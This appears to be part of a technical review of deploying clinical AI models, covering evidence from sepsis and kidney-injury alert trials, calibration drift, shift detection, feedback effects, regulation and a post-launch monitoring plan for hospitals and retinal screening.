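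Suppose a photograph has a 15% probability of referable disease and a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless referral. The model acting alone would refer the patient, at an expected cost of 0.85F. A grader who catches 80% of such cases and wrongly refers 5% of healthy patients would have an expected cost of

$$0.15\times0.20\times9F+0.85\times0.05F\approx0.31F$$

Asking this grader saves 0.54F minus the cost of their time. In a Spanish comparison covering 122 patients, the GPs caught only 43.2% of referable cases and wrongly referred 5.6% of the others. At those rates the expected cost is about 0.81F, so asking a GP saves almost nothing.

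A deferral rule learned from one group of clinicians can therefore be wrong for another. To fit a rule, a site needs past cases that include its clinicians' decisions and a reliable final diagnosis. It also needs to refit the rule when the staff change. The rule also depends on calibrated probabilities. If the photograph's real risk were 5%, the best decision for the model alone would be not to refer.

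### Benefits measured in patients

An alert can help patients even if the model behind it ranks them poorly. The best example is a 2019 randomised trial of Epic's original sepsis model at MetroHealth in Ohio, described in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The emergency department's doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts for about half of the 598 patients; for the rest, the system recorded the alerts without showing them. Patients with visible alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. Hospital Healthcare reports that hospital deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly.

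The trial is compatible with the poor results from Michigan and Houston. Those studies measured how well the score identifies patients, while the trial measured what happens when an alert also brings in a pharmacist who can speed up antibiotics. The trial was also small and took place in one emergency department.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies that compared care with and without a working AI tool, including the MetroHealth trial. Care processes improved consistently; for example, patients received antibiotics sooner. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of them were not randomised. The largest of the nine covered 19 US hospitals where nurses at a remote centre reviewed each alert before contacting the ward. Patients there were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of an alert than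 similar patients at hospitals that did not yet have the system.

The wider evidence on sepsis alerts is also encouraging but hard to interpret. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. Hospitals that introduce alerts often train staff and change their routines at the same time, which could explain part of the difference. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts had measured clinical outcomes.

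### Harm measured and harm inferred

The clearest measured harm comes from an alert that did not use a risk model. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. A simple rule detected a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For half of the patients, a message appeared whenever a doctor opened the record.

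Overall, the alerts made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without died, needed dialysis or got worse. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died (59 patients), compared with 8.6% of those without (33 patients). At the four teaching hospitals, patients with alerts were slightly less likely to die, but chance could explain the difference.

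The team had planned to compare hospitals but grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The two non-teaching hospitals contributed 765 patients, so the excess deaths could still be partly due to chance. Doctors who saw alerts ordered intravenous fluids somewhat more often, but neither this nor the other changes in care seemed to explain the deaths. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a later meta-analysis of 13 studies, found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury worsened in fewer patients.

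Better calibration would not have prevented these deaths, if the alerts did cause them, because the rule produced no probabilities. The trial shows that a correct alert can be useless or even dangerous when doctors have no proven treatment to offer. In the threshold formula, M is the harm that acting would prevent. If acting prevents nothing, M is zero and no probability is high enough to justify an alert.

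The evidence that Epic's sepsis models cause harm is indirect. The studies counted missed cases, late alerts and false alarms, but none measured whether patients died or suffered as a result. In Houston, 3,180 patients with sepsis had no alert. The study's definition of sepsis required antibiotics and blood cultures, so all these patients had received both. Doctors had therefore recognised the infection without an alert, though possibly later than they should have.

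That definition also leaves out the patients who matter most, those whose sepsis both the model and the doctors overlook. Nobody orders the tests and the antibiotics for them, so the study counts them as not having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. Only a review of the full records, including those of patients who died without a sepsis diagnosis, could find these cases.

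Undetected disease causes a similar problem in retinal screening. Pinto and colleagues calculate that NaIA-RD could decide most cases alone and cut the number of patients whose photographs people must view to less than a quarter, without missing sight-threatening disease in any patient a GP had referred. But the GPs often failed to refer patients who needed referral, and the calculation can't include disease that both they and the tool missed.

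## Monitoring the model after launch

A threshold that works at launch can stop working when treatment improves, a laboratory changes a test or a clinic buys a new camera. Patient outcomes are the best evidence of this, but they arrive last, so until then staff have to rely on earlier but less informative signals.

### How soon each signal arrives

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four models in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Transfers to intensive care appeared in the data within 1 to 3 days, sepsis diagnoses within 3 to 14 days, and specialists' diagnoses within 2 to 8 weeks. In retinal screening, expert grades take days to weeks to arrive, and referral results take months.

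| Signal | Typical delay | What a change can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs, unreadable photographs | Minutes to a day | A broken data feed, new testing habits or a camera problem |
| Average predicted risk, average confidence, alert or referral rate | Days to weeks, to collect enough patients | Different patients or faulty inputs |
| Expert grades for a sample of photographs | Days to weeks | More missed disease, more false alarms or poor calibration |
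| Hospital outcomes | Days for a transfer to intensive care, at least 30 days for 30-day mortality | Poor calibration or poor ranking |
| Results of eye referrals | Months | Missed disease or needless referrals |

Each signal needs a normal range. If a clinic screens 500 patients a week and usually refers 20% of them, chance alone will move the weekly rate between about 16.5% and 23.5%. A fall below that range deserves as much attention as a rise above it, because a model can be more certain about unfamiliar photographs than about familiar ones, as happened in the RETINA Benchmark.

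Whether staff detect a shift also depends on the period they compare. When Subasri and colleagues compared the COVID-19 period as a whole with earlier data from the Toronto hospitals, they detected no shift. With a rolling 14-day window, they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

### Checking confident cases too

As in the calibration check before launch, the photographs that graders read for monitoring have to include some that the model has cleared.

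Suppose a programme screens 10,000 patients. It sends 2,000 to clinicians, who find referable disease in 600, and clears the other 8,000. These figures don't show how many cases the programme missed, so graders check a random sample of 400 cleared patients and find disease in four. The sample is one in 20 of the cleared patients, so the programme has probably missed about 80 cases, which gives a sensitivity of 600/680, or 88%. Because the sample contains only four misses, the true sensitivity could be from about 75% to 96%.

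Graders can find more misses with the same 400 readings if they read a larger share of the doubtful cases. They might read 200 of the 1,000 least confident cleared cases and 200 of the other 7,000. Each miss in the first group then counts as 5 patients, and each miss in the second counts as 35. Calibration estimates need the same weights. Graders who read only doubtful cases would overlook failures like the one Mardhani found on the Chinese photographs, where the model assigned high confidence to many of the diseased eyes it missed.

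*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring of ARDA, a screening system developed with Google. About once a quarter, the team randomly drew some 400 images from all uses of the system and gave each to three graders. The results cover 4,537 patients at 45 sites in India between 2019 and mid-2023. ARDA identified 97.0% of the gradable photographs with severe or proliferative disease and graded the other four as moderate, so those patients still got a referral.

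These figures probably overstate the system's performance a little, because the team left out images on which the graders could not reach a consensus. One quarter's sample is too small to detect a modest decline. At the rates in the study, 400 images would include about 49 gradable photographs with moderate or worse disease. If the model caught 44 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 78% to 96%. The sample would include only about 13 severe or proliferative cases, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 77%.

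The sampling also showed that ARDA rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, while the graders rejected 13.1%. The share of ungradable photographs was about twice as high for patients over 60 as for younger ones, so a clinic should track it by age as well as by camera.

### Calibration drift over the years

The best-known early evidence comes from US Veterans Affairs hospitals. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) describes seven models built on 2003 admissions and tested on the next nine years. All overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The error grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that the models' AUCs stayed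 around 0.75 while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also found steady ranking and worsening calibration in models of death within 30 days of admission.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% because patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. A hospital that tracked only predicted risk would have expected deaths to rise.

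Intensive-care data show a milder drift in model performance. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, analysed 25,344 admissions to 34 Polish units between 2010 and 2020. They divided the admissions into five periods, fitted a model on the earlier ones and tested it on the next. On new periods, the AUC was between 0.752 and 0.795 and the calibration slope was between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period, the model predicted 44.4% mortality, but 40.5% of patients died. Adjusting the intercept would correct most of that error.

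Kopanitsa's four models changed faster. Each cell gives figures for validation before launch, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

| Model | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome predicted from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

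In the first two models, the slope fell clearly within six months, while the AUC barely moved at first and fell later. The scan model had the largest drop in AUC and the smallest drop in slope, which is a reason to track both.

Calibration got worse as more inputs were missing when the model ran. In the ward and sepsis models, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Changes in patient demographics had little association with calibration. These are associations in four anonymised models at one organisation, so they can't show that the missing data caused the drift. But missing inputs are easy to count and visible immediately.

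The largest recent study, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), also tested automatic recalibration. It trained random forests on Veterans Affairs operations from 2013 and tracked the models' performance through 2023, using 1.74 million operations in all. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and calibration and accuracy got worse for all three. A monitoring program updated a calibration curve as outcomes arrived and recalibrated a model when the error grew. It recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

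The updates came at irregular intervals. All three models needed one in 2014, the year after training, and the readmission model needed two in 2020. An annual review would have come too late for some of these changes and been unnecessary in other years.

Recalibration stabilised the calibration of all three models, but it lowered the readmission model's sensitivity below its starting level, probably because correcting overestimated risks moved some patients below the fixed threshold. The pneumonia model's accuracy had fallen more for Black patients than for White patients, and the updates improved it for both groups without closing the gap. A site that recalibrates should therefore review its threshold and repeat the checks for each group.

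Drift can be small. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that a heart-risk model for British general practice overestimated risk slightly more at later dates. A model's ability to rank patients by risk can also last for years. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 still had an AUC of 0.85 for predicting death in 2018. But Nestor and colleagues found that ranking failed suddenly when the Boston hospital replaced its record software.

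Much less is known about drift in retinal models. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large report on how an approved eye-disease AI product performed after launch, and its main results pool more than four years of data.

### Why a shift alarm doesn't measure harm

A shift test compares old and new data and estimates how likely a difference that large would be by chance. It doesn't measure whether the difference affects the predictions, and with enough patients it will detect differences too small to matter. Testing many inputs separately also produces false alarms. The Toronto model had 91 inputs, so testing each at the usual 5% level would give four or five false alarms per check on average, even if nothing had changed.

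*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compares shift alarms with loss of coverage, mainly using supply-chain records rather than clinical ones. Lee trained models for eight tasks, such as predicting payment terms, on records from before February 2020, then used data from the first months of the pandemic to set cut-offs for prediction sets with a target of 90% coverage. On later data, three standard shift tests raised an alarm for all eight tasks, but coverage ranged from 12.4% to 99.9%. The strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19.

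The alarms were uniform partly because Lee set the threshold for one measure, the population stability index, at 0.002 instead of the usual 0.1. Two of the three worst models failed because they relied mainly on the sales document number, and nearly all of these numbers in the later data were new.

Lee suggests measuring before launch how much a model relies on its most important input. Across 16 tasks, including some outside the supply chain, heavier reliance went with a larger loss of coverage (rank correlation 0.85). The measure worked for gradient boosting but poorly for random forests and neural networks, so it would not help with most retinal models.

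Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested the same problem on chest X-rays. Each of their two networks turned an image into 1,024 features, which its last layer combined into scores for five conditions. The features can change in 1,019 independent directions without changing any of the five scores. The team made six such changes. A monitor of the features raised an alarm for all six, while a monitor of the scores raised none.

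They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the score monitor in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score worsened, while the feature monitors predicted this no better than assuming the same average harm every time. However, a feature-based measure best predicted loss of AUC, so a site can't rely on one monitor for every kind of harm. The alterations were artificial and both networks ranked even the unaltered X-rays poorly, so the exact figures may not carry over to a working clinic.

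A monitor can also detect a real shift that has little effect on a model's predictions. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services uses to choose chronic patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, its monitor detected a shift in the results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. In a simulation of the following 18 months, the shift changed the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients.

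Shift tests can also miss a change that affects only the outcome, such as a better treatment. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates calibration without outcomes, from summaries such as the average risk score. It learns from past data how those summaries relate to calibration, so it could miss such a change too. An alarm is a good reason to collect labels quickly, but collection should continue even without one.

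### When a useful alert makes the model look wrong

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death under usual care. An alert leads to earlier treatment, and 20 die instead of 40. The model now seems to overestimate their risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrates on these outcomes, the model will give the next 100 similar patients a 20% risk. If the alert threshold is 25%, these patients will not trigger an alert, and if they therefore miss the earlier treatment, 40 will die.

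The original 40% described what would happen without the alert. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a hospital using the model never observes that outcome. Feedback can also make a model look better, for example if a sepsis alert leads doctors to test more patients and record more sepsis. Two of Kopanitsa's models triggered alerts or escalation lists, so feedback may have contributed to their drift, in either direction.

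A hospital can reduce the problem by recording which patients triggered an alert, whether staff saw it and what treatment followed. Outcomes for patients below the threshold are less affected, so they give a fairer check of calibration at low risks. For high risks, a randomised trial gives the cleanest comparison, like the one at MetroHealth that recorded some alerts without showing them. If staff are already convinced that the alert helps, introducing it on different wards at different times may be easier to justify.

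Feedback is a smaller problem in retinal screening because later treatment doesn't change what the original photograph showed. Seeing the model's answer may still influence graders, so those who read the monitoring sample should not see it.

### What regulators require

Software that looks for retinopathy in photographs is a medical device in the US, the EU and the UK. Health-record models are classified less uniformly. US law exempts some decision-support software if it doesn't analyse images and if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

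In the US, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and significant changes to a device generally need a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since late 2022, the law has also allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how they will be tested. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. Device law doesn't generally require a hospital to test a model on its own patients.

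The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices in use, and significant changes to a device can require a new assessment. The AI Act adds monitoring duties for manufacturers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them, but these duties do not apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents. England's DCB0160 standard makes health organisations responsible for managing the clinical risks of the software they deploy.

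None of these rules sets a general limit on calibration error or a minimum number of local labels, so much of the monitoring depends on the site. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024 only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI tools after launch. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, such monitoring rarely has funding.

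### A monitoring plan

Before launch, a site should record the normal range of each signal, choose its triggers and name the person who can switch the model off. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for a stop, and advises finding the cause of a problem before retraining. The numbers in the plan below are starting points that a site should adjust to its volume and to the harm each mistake would cause.

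| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An important input is missing twice as often as at launch, or the share of unreadable photographs rises by half | Find the cause within days, and have clinicians assess the affected patients without the model |
| Over at least 200 events, predicted and observed totals differ by more than 25%, but ranking is unchanged | Rule out feedback, then recalibrate |
| A random sample of 400 cleared photographs contains nine or more with referable disease, when the programme planned for four | Refer more cases, and read all photographs from any camera or group with excess misses |
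| The whole 95% interval for sensitivity or AUC lies below the minimum set at launch, or a serious fault has no quick repair | Withdraw the model and return to the previous way of working |

The second trigger uses 200 events because, with that many, chance alone can move the observed total by only about 14%, so a gap of 25% is unlikely to be due to chance. A ward with 1,000 patients a month and a 6% event rate would need a little over three months to collect that many. In the third row, if the true rate were still 1%, chance would produce nine or more misses only about 2% of the time.

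*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends adjusting the model's intercept and slope first and retraining only if that fails. Referring more patients takes more of clinicians' time, and it catches more disease only if the model still ranks patients well.

If staff already know why a model is failing, the clinic should withdraw it without waiting for statistical proof. For example, if a software update swaps the colour channels in every photograph, the clinic should stop using the model that day. Before restarting it, the clinic can run the repaired version on new patients without showing the results, and compare its answers with the graders'.
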